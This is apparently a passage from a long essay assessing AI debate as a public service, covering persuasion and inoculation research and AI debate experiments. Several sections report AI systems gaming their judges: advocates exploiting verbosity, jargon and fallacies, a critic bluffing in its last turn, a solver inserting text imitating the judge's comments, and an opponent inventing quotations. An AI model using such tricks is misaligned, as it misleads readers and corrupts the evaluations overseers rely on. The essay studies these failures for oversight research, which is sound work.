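None of the proofs covers an untrained person reading a single debate in ordinary prose, but some of the rules could still help. The most useful is probably that an opponent must name one exact sentence and say what is wrong with it. A public service could enforce this rule, and it would give the reader something small to check.

Many public arguments are also less fragile than a chain of 100 steps because they rest on several separate reasons. Brown-Cohen and Irving argued that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they did not know whether a human judge shown three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Someone reading about masks might count five studies as five reasons without noticing that all used the same survey. Short turns, like the 100 words that Carro and colleagues allowed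 their advocates, rule out 100 explicit steps but leave much of the reasoning unstated.

The probabilities in prover-estimator debate would be harder to use. An advocate who gives every step a 99% probability but rejects the conclusion may be right, but will sound confused. Barnes and Christiano described a related problem. If the honest probability for a claim is 98% and a liar says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will prefer the liar 98% of the time. They solved this by scoring debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, which penalises the liar heavily in the other 2% of cases. This works in training, where the average score matters, but a reader who sees one debate will usually see the liar do better.

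Shared biases are a problem for all these methods, because the proofs use human judgement as the standard of truth. When a commenter asked what would happen if people always found pleasant claims more probable, Irving agreed that such a bias could make the conclusion wrong even if someone checked every branch of the argument.

A liar debating in free prose may not need an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano saw debaters use obfuscated arguments in unstructured debates, but were less sure that these made a difference, because a liar could also be vague or deliberately misread the opponent. For their own experiments, they began to screen judges, accepting only people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test. A public service would also have to work for people who would not pass that test.

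## The argument that hearing both sides makes people harder to mislead

Showing people debates could be useful even when the truth doesn't win. Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people who have heard the arguments against a view, along with replies to them, often hold on to that view better when someone attacks it later. If AI debates had the same effect, a user who had read one about universal basic income would be harder for a chatbot to persuade the following week, even if neither advocate had clearly won. But this research is about how firmly people hold a view, not whether the view is right.

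### One-sided and two-sided messages

A one-sided message gives only arguments for the speaker's position: "A basic income would reduce poverty, because everyone would have enough to live on." A two-sided non-refutational message adds an opposing argument without answering it: "A basic income would reduce poverty, although it would cost a great deal." A two-sided refutational message states the opposing argument and rebuts it: "Opponents say a basic income would cost too much, but people on good salaries would pay most of theirs back in tax."

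In April 1945, the US Army worried that soldiers expected the war with Japan to end soon, so Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield compared two radio programmes. Schramm (1960) reprinted the study in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. Both programmes concluded that the war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. One spent 15 minutes on the difficulties, such as the distances and the size of the Japanese army. The other added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority, and argued that the war would still be long. The longer programme was therefore partly refutational, but it did not present the best case for a short war.

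The soldiers first estimated the length of the war in what looked like a general survey. About a week later, they heard one of the programmes in an ordinary orientation meeting and then estimated again. A control group heard neither programme. The table gives the percentage of men who moved to a longer estimate minus the percentage who moved to a shorter one, corrected for changes in the control group.

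| Soldiers | One side | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected less than two years | 36% | 48% |
| Had expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

Each programme reached 214 men, and their overall net effects were almost identical. The two-sided programme did better with men who disagreed at the start and with those who had more schooling. It did worst with less educated men who already expected a long war. Among them, the one-sided programme moved a net 64% to a longer estimate, compared with a net −3% for the two-sided programme. This group was small, but the researchers calculated that a difference that large had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. They thought a negative effect would be especially likely if such men had not known or considered the opposing arguments before. A debate could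 have the same effect on a user who holds the correct view but has never heard a good case against it.

Neither programme mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan. Of the men who heard the two-sided programme, 23% pointed this out, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided programme. Among optimists who were counting on Soviet help, 37% thought the two-sided programme had done a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided programme. People seem to expect anything presented as covering both sides to be complete. A debate is more openly presented that way than a radio talk, so it would lose credibility with users who notice a missing argument. Users who have never heard of the argument would not know it was missing.

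Lumsdaine and Irving Janis tested resistance directly in an experiment published in 1953. High-school students heard a programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. Some heard a one-sided version, and others heard a version that included opposing arguments. A week later, half of each group heard a second programme that argued the opposite. Among students who did not hear the second programme, the two versions were about equally persuasive, with net changes of 64% and 69% towards the first programme's view. Among students who did hear it, the net change was 2% for the one-sided version and 61% for the two-sided version.

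This very large difference is the best evidence for the claim that hearing both sides protects people. But the protection had little to do with the truth. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, soon after the students took part, so those who resisted the second programme may have been resisting the more accurate one. The soldiers' programmes were also wrong, since Japan surrendered about three months after Germany.

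### Why answering an objection matters more than mentioning it

Daniel O'Keefe collected 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages in a 1999 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the main results. Across 42 studies, two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, two-sided messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −0.05. Both effects are small. If half of all participants ended up agreeing with the speaker, a correlation of 0.08 would correspond to about 54% agreement after the refuting message and 46% after the one-sided one.

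Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found the same order for the three kinds of message. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) also found it, in an experiment that used 17 messages to check that the pattern did not depend on a particular topic or wording.

The likely explanation is that mentioning an objection without answering it gives the audience a reason to disagree, whereas answering it gives them a reply they can use when they meet the objection elsewhere. If so, a debate in which the advocates don't answer each other's objections would make users easier to mislead, because they would collect objections to both positions and replies to neither. Requiring each advocate to respond to a specific sentence of the opponent's would help here, as it would with long and obscure arguments.

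Even so, nobody can count on the refutational advantage in a particular case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same 107 studies and estimated where the result of a new study would probably fall. With both kinds of two-sided message pooled, the average difference from one-sided messages was almost exactly zero, and the range for a new study ran from −0.28 to 0.27. They looked at 30 such choices a persuader might make, including humour and the use of stories, and tried to narrow the ranges by specifying the audience or the type of message, but this hardly helped. Even with two conditions specified, 99% of the ranges still included both positive and negative effects.

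These meta-analyses also mostly compare how persuasive messages are, whereas the claim about debate concerns how people respond to later attempts to change their minds. Research on inoculation is more relevant to that claim.

### Inoculation against persuasion

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared resistance to persuasion with resistance to disease. A vaccine contains a weakened virus, which prompts the body to make antibodies. McGuire thought a weakened argument could similarly prompt people to prepare their defences. First, a person has to realise that their belief is open to attack, which researchers call *threat*. They then read an argument against the belief that is too weak to change their mind, along with a refutation. Together, these steps give them a reason to think up and rehearse further replies, and some material to work with.

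McGuire tested the theory on beliefs that hardly anyone questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often. People had never needed to defend these beliefs, so a good attack could weaken them a lot. He also compared refutation with giving people extra reasons for what they already believed. McGuire (1961) predicted that these supporting arguments would do little on their own but would help when combined with refuted objections, because the objections would shock people into paying attention to the supporting arguments.

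In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. The students believed that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education matters. One group read essays that raised and refuted arguments against these beliefs, another read essays containing only supporting arguments, and a control group read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both beliefs. On a 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read the refutations, 2.22 in the control group and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments, so supporting arguments alone gave no protection.

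Inoculation helped only modestly. Before the attack, the refutational essays had left students slightly less convinced than the control group, so the gap afterwards was only 0.6 of a point. On antibiotics alone, inoculation was not clearly better than reading nothing. Fransen and colleagues also excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief after the first session, so the study provides little evidence about people who already have doubts. Users of a debate service would often have doubts, since that is a common reason to look something up.

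A debate exposes people to opposing arguments and their refutations, as McGuire's inoculation experiments did. But in his experiments, the researchers chose which belief to protect, kept the opposing argument weak and made sure the refutation prevailed. An AI advocate arguing to win will make the strongest argument it can, which in McGuire's analogy is closer to exposing people to the live virus. Since each advocate attacks the other, a user might leave well prepared to defend either position, or feeling that neither is defensible.

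Newer versions of inoculation, often called prebunking, avoid the problem of choosing a belief to protect. They use games or short videos to teach people to recognise manipulative techniques on any subject. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling credible from manipulative content. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), a field study on Instagram, found an effect that lasted five months. Users who saw the material were also more likely to click a link to learn more.

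Five months is impressive for something people scroll past, but how much this would help against a persuasive chatbot is not clear. Studies of prebunking tend to measure how credible people find a misleading post and whether they would share it, the two outcomes in *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a review of 40 studies. Fransen and colleagues point out that people can recognise information as misleading and still be influenced by it. The AI systems Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, so someone who has learned to spot emotional language may find nothing to object to in 37 calmly worded factual claims, some of them false.

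### When two messages compete

Political scientists have studied a situation closer to debate, in which people hear two rival *frames*. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises one consideration over others. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked Americans about government spending on the poor. Some heard that the spending would help poor people get ahead, some heard that it would mean higher taxes, and others heard both. People who heard only one frame tended to move towards it, even when it ran against their usual political values. Those who heard both were more likely to give the answer that fitted their values. The study found the same pattern when it asked whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally, using frames about free speech and the risk of violence.

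For political questions, this is perhaps the most encouraging finding in the literature. It suggests that a second speaker can free people from the influence of the first, without anyone having to decide which speaker is correct. It is much less encouraging for factual questions, because people cannot use their values to determine whether a cloth mask blocks aerosols. Falling back on those values may only lead them to rate evidence that suits their views as stronger, which psychologists call biased assimilation.

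Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) showed that the result also depends on how strong the frames are, where "strong" means only that people found the argument compelling. They first had people rate various arguments, then used strong and weak ones in experiments on limits to urban growth and on a hate group's rally. Two strong opposing frames roughly cancelled out. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong one, even when the weak one was repeated. A weak frame sometimes pushed people away from the position it supported. If one AI advocate has the more compelling case for a false answer, these experiments give no reason to think that hearing the other side will return people to their original opinion.

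Timing also matters. In later experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but those who had formed a firm opinion after the first message tended to keep it. This is an argument for presenting the two sides together, as a debate does, rather than hoping that people will get a balanced picture by talking to rival chatbots on different days.

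A study of beliefs about climate change found that misleading information can cancel out the effect of accurate information. The University of Cambridge reported that people who saw a pie chart of the scientific consensus raised their estimate of how many scientists agree by 20 percentage points on average. People who saw only the website of a petition disputing the consensus lowered theirs by 9 points. Those who saw the chart and then the petition ended up within 0.5 points of where they had begun. Sander van der Linden, who led the research, said that conflicting messages can leave people "feeling back at square one".

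Seeing both was better than seeing only the petition, but it wiped out almost all of the gain from hearing only the truth. Whether hearing both sides protects a user therefore depends on what the user would otherwise have heard, so the earlier distinction between an unreliable assistant and one built to be accurate matters here too.

Two other groups in the study received a warning before they saw the petition. A general warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved a gain of about 6.5 points. A more detailed one, which explained what was wrong with this particular petition, preserved nearly 13. So refutation worked much better than opposition alone. But the researchers could write the warning because they already knew which message was misleading. A debate service assigns one advocate to each side without knowing which side is misleading, or at least without acting on that knowledge,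 and the advocate defending the petition would have had a chance to reply to the warning.

### From human messages to AI advocates

In the experiments on two-sided messages and inoculation, a single author controlled both sides and could choose objections that were easy to answer and end on the answer. In an AI debate, the objections come from an opponent that is trying to win, which can choose the most damaging ones and respond to the rebuttal. An advantage is that users should meet the arguments they are likely to hear elsewhere. But the rebuttal is no longer guaranteed to succeed, and the evidence that hearing both sides makes people harder to mislead comes from experiments in which it was.

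*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* comes closer, because it involves two separate speakers. In six experiments, people encountered someone who argued against established science on subjects such as vaccination. In some conditions, another speaker responded by correcting the facts or exposing the rhetorical techniques. People's attitudes were damaged most when nobody answered the denier, and either kind of response reduced the damage. Combining the two worked no better than using one. These results support having an opponent answer a false message that people have already encountered, but not introducing one so that an opponent can answer it, which a service that assigns two sides would sometimes do.

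Most of the recent large experiments on AI persuasion used one persuader at a time, so they cannot settle whether hearing both sides makes people harder to mislead. They include work by Hackenburg and colleagues, work by Velez and colleagues, and two experiments by Lisa Argyle and her colleagues, which Petrova (2026) describes in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. In Argyle's experiments, nearly 3,700 American adults gave their views on immigration or on what schools should teach, and an AI system then argued against those views. Some participants read a single paragraph, some read a paragraph tailored to their background, and others had a six-turn conversation. Views moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing side, and neither tailoring nor conversation worked better than the single paragraph.

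That result hints that people mainly need to see the other side's argument. If so, a debate service could print a short opposing case beneath an assistant's answer, which might have much of the effect of a long exchange with far less reading. The evidence for this is only tentative, because nobody in Argyle's experiments defended the participants' original views. The experiments show how far an opposing argument can change people's views, but not what happens when people hear both sides argued.

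Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues used two opposing AI systems, but they measured people's beliefs only just before and after the debate. Testing whether a debate makes people harder to mislead requires a third measurement, after a later attempt to mislead them. An experiment could follow the 1953 design almost exactly. Some people would read an AI debate, others would talk to a single assistant, and a week later a chatbot would try to convince both groups of something false. Without such an experiment, the case for lasting protection from AI debate rests on analogy with human messages.

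A debate implicitly warns users, because they know from the start that both systems are trying to persuade them and what each will argue. There is some direct evidence about such warnings. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, note that earlier reviewers distinguished between these two pieces of information. A warning that somebody intends to persuade you usually increases resistance, while a warning about the topic and position can either increase resistance or make people more open to the message.

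DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether warning people about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive. The 2,144 American participants held views that most academic economists reject, for example about the benefits of rent control. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to talk them out of these views over three rounds. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and the share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. A milder warning that mentioned bias without naming a party had less effect.

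People who received the strong warning wrote more and argued more, which is roughly what McGuire hoped threat would make people do. But in this experiment, the system they argued against was telling them what most economists think. An advocate that accused its opponent of political bias could provoke the same resistance whichever of them was right, so a debate service would have good reason to forbid such accusations unless the advocate identified a specific error. The warning also made people less willing to let an AI system challenge their opinions again.

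## The argument that the better persuader wins

An advocate that accuses its opponent of political bias may win a reader over without showing that the opponent is wrong. Sceptics expect debate to produce many tactics like this, because the judge decides who wins. An advocate therefore benefits from anything that reliably sways the judge, even if it is irrelevant to the question. If people tend to favour long or technical arguments, for example, an advocate can make such arguments for either answer.

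Supporters reply that the opponent will expose the trick. That helps only if the exposure moves the judge more than the trick did. If it doesn't, the opponent does better by copying the trick. Suppose the honest advocate wins 60% of debates when both sides write plainly, and using jargon raises a side's chance of winning by ten percentage points. If only the liar uses jargon, the honest advocate wins half the time. If both use it, the honest advocate wins about 60% again, but the debate is harder to read. Tricks that both sides can use may therefore do limited damage, but those an honest advocate cannot copy, such as inventing a quotation, are more serious.

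The worry has some theoretical support. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest advocates win. The paper urgently calls for ways to prevent judge hacking, which is another name for judge exploitation.

### Four tricks in detective stories

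In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the sceptics' claim on people. They built AI debates from four short mysteries with known solutions. In one, a high-school quarterback has vanished. His mother says she came home to find his packed lunch still on the kitchen counter, but the narrator has seen the lunch in his school locker. In fact, she has locked him in at home because she thinks football is dangerous. One advocate accused the mother, and the other accused the quarterback of faking his own disappearance. The wrong answer was always the innocent suspect whom readers had most often thought guilty.

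Each advocate spoke three times, first laying out facts, then making its accusation, then rebutting the other side. Both advocates had the full story and could not invent evidence, while the human judges read only the debate. Four debates used the original speeches. In the other 64, an AI rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a particular bias. The rewritten side was the true one in half of those 64 debates.

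| Manipulation | What the advocate did | Shift towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length and gave one more supporting reason | 11.1 points |
| Anchoring | Rearranged facts so that early ones would colour the rest | 9.2 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added no substance | 7.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 points |

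The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit. Together, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). Liu and colleagues defined this figure as half the full swing, so people named a suspect about 17 points more often when that suspect's accuser used a manipulation than when the opposing accuser did. No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, and the researchers could not tell whether some worked better than others.

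The researchers screened the rewritten debates on six AI models. They kept a debate only if the manipulation changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and no model's verdict in the opposite direction. So 8.6 points is the effect of tricks that had already worked on an AI, and jargon or length in general may have a smaller effect. I don't count this against the study, because an advocate trained to win would also keep the tricks that work.

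A bigger problem is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same as in the plain version. If one side used a straw man, the opponent could not point it out, because the rebuttal had been written for the plain speech, which the reader never saw. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway people even when the other side has a chance to respond, but in their debates the other side had no chance to respond to the manipulation. The study shows the effect of tricks that go unanswered, while the argument for debate depends on the opponent answering them. It also did not test debates in which both sides used the same trick, so it does not show whether the effects would cancel out.

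The judges' accuracy was also close to chance. They were right 63% of the time when the advocate accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that advocate spoke second, so they sided with the first speaker about as often when that speaker was right (63%) as when that speaker was wrong (59%). Speaking order may not fully explain the difference in accuracy, because the same side always spoke first in each of the four stories, and some stories may have been harder. Either way, people who can barely tell which side is right are easy to sway, and the same tricks might have less effect when the evidence is clearer.

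Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used a trick, and 11% could name the type of trick. Those who identified the side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. Spotting a trick may protect people from it, but the question came after the verdict, so some people may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

Liu and colleagues apply their findings to the public and doubt that showing users competing arguments from AI systems would necessarily make them harder to persuade. They also point out that their advocates did not even tailor the tricks to individual readers. Tailoring may matter less than they think, since the large UK study of political persuasion found that it added little.

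### What advocates learn when winning pays

The advocates in the detective study used tricks because the researchers told them to. Experiments that train models to win show whether the models find such tricks on their own. So far, these experiments have used AI judges and mostly math problems, whose answers the researchers can check.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, had one model propose a solution to a competition problem and another attack it, after which a weaker AI judge accepted or rejected the solution. The attacking model, which researchers often call a critic, was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution, so it was an opposing advocate. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that the work was incomplete and inadequate. In a longer version, it learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and then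 denounce it in its final turn, when the other model could no longer reply. The AI judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger AI judge did too, but the increase was slower.

The solutions kept improving. Even a model that expects to lose does best by offering its best answer, and a developer who wants good solutions can throw the attacks away. But a member of the public who read the attack would have come away believing that a correct answer was wrong. Debate training can therefore give the developer good solutions while producing debates that mislead their readers. Wells and colleagues are cautious about the improvement because the results they present come from one set of runs and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the single-model comparison.

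Google DeepMind got a better result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where a model solved mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge decided whether each answer was right. With no opponent, the solver learned to insert passages written to look like the judge's own comments. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With an opponent, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level.

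Training on verified answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap, or only two percentage points. The stability probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

This success depended on word limits. In early experiments without them, the opponent's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the AI judge tended to favour longer replies. The main runs capped its replies at 50, 100 or 150 words. The DeepMind researchers think that, without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. Even at 150 words, the opponent started using bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although the solver's accuracy held up. The limits also have a drawback, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

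In some runs, the researchers told the opponent to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded, just like an opponent told to make the strongest case it could. When the researchers weakened the AI judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the opponent made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. This is closer to what sceptics fear than anything in the detective stories, because an honest advocate has no equivalent of a made-up quotation.

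Another experiment bears on whether truth has an advantage. The researchers first rewarded a model for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, which it learned to do reasonably well. They then rewarded it for convincing the AI judge of the right verdict, and it improved slowly. They do not know why, but suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the model to learn from. A model can evidently identify a wrong answer and still have trouble convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong.

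Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) studied the same pressure without training anything. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and favoured those an AI judge rated highest. On programming problems, this made solutions more convincing but less accurate. On visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval is not always harmful. Adding an opponent countered the harm on programming problems and on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting the opponent's most effective attacks did not clearly improve results further.

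That last result is mildly reassuring for a public service. If an ordinary model asked to find faults provides most of the benefit, the service does not have to train an opponent to win and risk teaching it to bluff. But the experiment covered few problems, and the researchers could not rule out that stronger selection would have changed the result.

### Making judges harder to exploit

The best evidence for word limits comes from AI judges. The nearest test with people is by Hackenburg and colleagues. In it, an AI held to human length and speed lost its lead over coached debaters, but nobody argued the other side. Carro and colleagues did not compare their 100-word turns with longer ones. Nobody has yet shown that a word limit makes people better judges of an AI debate.

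A limit also doesn't stop an opponent from bluffing in its last turn. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the opponent heavily when the other model can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They had not tested either change and worry that each fix will only lead to a subtler trick. Carro and colleagues had both advocates write at the same time in every round, because their earlier work had found a bias towards whoever spoke second. Liu and colleagues found the opposite bias, so fixing the speaking order seems unwise.

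Letting the accused side reply is a simpler change. In the DeepMind experiments, a rebuttal from the solver nearly made up for weakening the AI judge. The judge went back to checking mathematical details, even though the solver's rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

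Liu and colleagues suggest that people use a checklist before deciding, as others have proposed for courtroom judges. It would cover the evidence for each side, the logic, and how well each side had answered the other. In the detective study, participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. That makes a checklist worth trying, but these participants may just have been more careful readers, or may have read debates in which the physical evidence was unusually clear. Nobody has tested a checklist on people judging AI debates.

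Juries can help or hurt, depending on whether the jurors make the same mistakes. If seven jurors judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 71% of the time. If they share a weakness, and a trick that exploits it leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 29% of the time, so the trick succeeds more often against the jury than against a single juror.

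This is why Voudouris and colleagues recommend diverse juries. Carro and colleagues found that voting improved the accuracy of human judges, but their advocates had not learned to exploit anyone. In their experiments with AI judges, discussion among seven copies of one model slightly lowered accuracy, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Discussion among seven judges drawn from several models and given different personas raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among three copies of one model, judges outnumbered by the other two gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than an incorrect one (17.7%), but this pattern reversed with varied judges. It is not yet known whether varied human juries would resist a trained advocate, and someone reading alone has no jury unless the service shows how other readers voted.

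Developers can also try to build a better judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school mathematics to win approval from various AI judges, with no opposing debater. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less by the end. The smallest judge in one family came to accept nearly all the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start, while a judge almost five times its size from the same family came to accept about 40% of them. The larger judge still approved a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Equally large judges from different families differed widely, so size alone did not guarantee that a judge would be hard to fool.

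Anthropic (2023) planned to train the judge on debates about questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, similarly trained an AI judge to be calibrated, so that its confidence matched how often it was right. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the AI judge in earlier work believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. With the calibrated judge, accuracy rose as the advocates became better at winning.

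This counts against the sceptics, who would expect better persuaders to make judges less accurate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also found that more persuasive advocates raised accuracy. In both studies, judges answered questions about a story they could not read, so an advocate could win by finding a good quotation. More persuasive advocates may improve accuracy less when there is no passage to quote.

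A service cannot retrain its readers the way a laboratory retrains an AI judge, but it could give them practice with feedback. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes research into whether other aids would help human judges, including more time to reflect, discussion with others and the chance to question the stronger model. It also recommends testing cross-examination again, because more recent experiments with human debaters have left it out.

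The easiest precaution may be to avoid training advocates on readers' verdicts. A service that asked readers to pick a winner and rewarded its models accordingly would recreate the conditions in which an opponent learned to denounce correct solutions. Leaving out that training would remove the incentive to discover new tricks, but an operator could still tell one advocate to use familiar ones, as Liu and colleagues did.

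## The argument that opposing voices leave people polarised or in doubt

Hearing two advocates disagree could do harm even if both argue fairly. Readers might become polarised, accepting the arguments for the side they already favoured, dismissing the others and becoming more extreme. They might also be left in doubt, concluding that a question is open when the evidence has settled it. Evidence for one harm is not evidence for the other, because polarisation moves people away from the middle while doubt moves them towards it.

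### Why researchers expected polarisation

The best-known evidence for polarisation comes from an experiment at Stanford University by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, published in 1979. They surveyed 151 students and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. They saw each study's result first, then its method, some criticisms and the replies to them. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, by the political scientists Guess and Coppock (2020), reproduces the students' average ratings, on scales from −8 to 8.

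| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in view after the results alone | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Reported change in view after the criticisms and replies | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Each group gave a higher quality rating to the study that agreed with it, which is the classic example of biased assimilation. Each group also said it had moved further in the direction it already leaned, which suggests polarisation.

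When students had seen only the results, both groups said their views had moved towards each study's finding. Supporters said the study that found no deterrence had made them 0.7 points less favourable. After reading the criticisms and replies, they said the same study had made them 0.7 points *more* favourable. This pattern is worrying for debate because debate consists largely of criticisms and replies.

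In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) found similar habits among 262 political science students at Stony Brook University. The students rated eight arguments about gun control or affirmative action, four on each side, taken from campaign groups' publications. The researchers repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside, but students with strong views and the third who knew most about politics generally rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Both groups also spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When some students listed their thoughts about these arguments, most of the thoughts were critical.

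In a separate task, students chose eight arguments to read from a board of 16, each labelled with its source. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments for their own side 70 to 75% of the time. Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after both tasks. Knowledgeable students' attitudes became more extreme, by about 27% among those who rated the arguments on affirmative action. Students who had rated the arguments more even-handedly did not polarise significantly. If these results apply to AI debate, well-informed users with strong opinions are the most at risk of polarising.

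### Measuring the change instead of asking about it

Lord, Ross and Lepper asked the students how much their views had changed, rather than comparing their views before and after. People may be poor judges of how much their own views change. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported their own change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared answers from before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. They distinguished it from cases where someone with no opinion forms a moderate one, which does little harm.

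Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 experiment online with 118 people and got the same results, with even larger reported changes. To fix what they considered its main flaw, the lack of a comparison group, they then had 686 people each read a randomly chosen pair of studies. Some read two that found deterrence, some read two that found the opposite, and others read conflicting or inconclusive pairs. Everyone rated their views on a seven-point scale before and after reading. People who read two studies in favour of deterrence ended up believing in it about one point more than people who read two against. This was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

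For debate, the most useful comparison is between people who read one study on each side and people who read two inconclusive ones. Belief in deterrence was about 0.3 points higher after the conflicting studies than after the inconclusive ones, among both supporters and opponents, although the difference was statistically significant only among opponents. If conflicting evidence polarised people, it should have strengthened supporters' belief and weakened opponents'.

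Guess and Coppock also showed 1,169 people two videos each about the US minimum wage. People who watched one video on each side wanted an average minimum wage of between $9.30 and $9.99 an hour, depending on the pair, compared with $9.23 among those who watched neutral videos. The two sides therefore roughly cancelled out. But one of the four opposing pairs left opinions significantly more spread out, with a standard deviation of $4.28 instead of $2.77. Guess and Coppock point out that this can happen if the videos move some people further than others, even if nobody moves away from the view a video argues for. That is a fair answer to the charge of backlash, but the public is still more divided if its opinions are more spread out.

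Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that nearly everybody who meets a persuasive message moves a little in its direction, including people who dislike it. In one experiment, people read a Republican senator's newspaper article in favour of a flat tax. Among participants recruited online, support rose by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Coppock puts the typical effect of such messages at about five percentage points, of which a third to a half remains after ten days. The flat-tax shifts were not quite parallel, since the gap between the parties grew by more than half a point. But both parties moved in the same direction, which the theory of polarisation does not predict.

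Taber and Lodge measured polarisation directly, but Coppock objects that students who chose their own arguments did not receive balanced information. Somebody who reads six arguments against gun control and two in favour may simply be following the majority of what they read. This is a good objection to the task with the board, but students also polarised when everyone rated the same eight arguments. The more general objection there is that no group answered twice without reading anything in between, so nobody can tell whether the arguments caused the change. The objection about choice is encouraging for debate, because a reader who follows a whole debate sees both sides, although readers can still skip one advocate's turns.

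### How often corrections backfire

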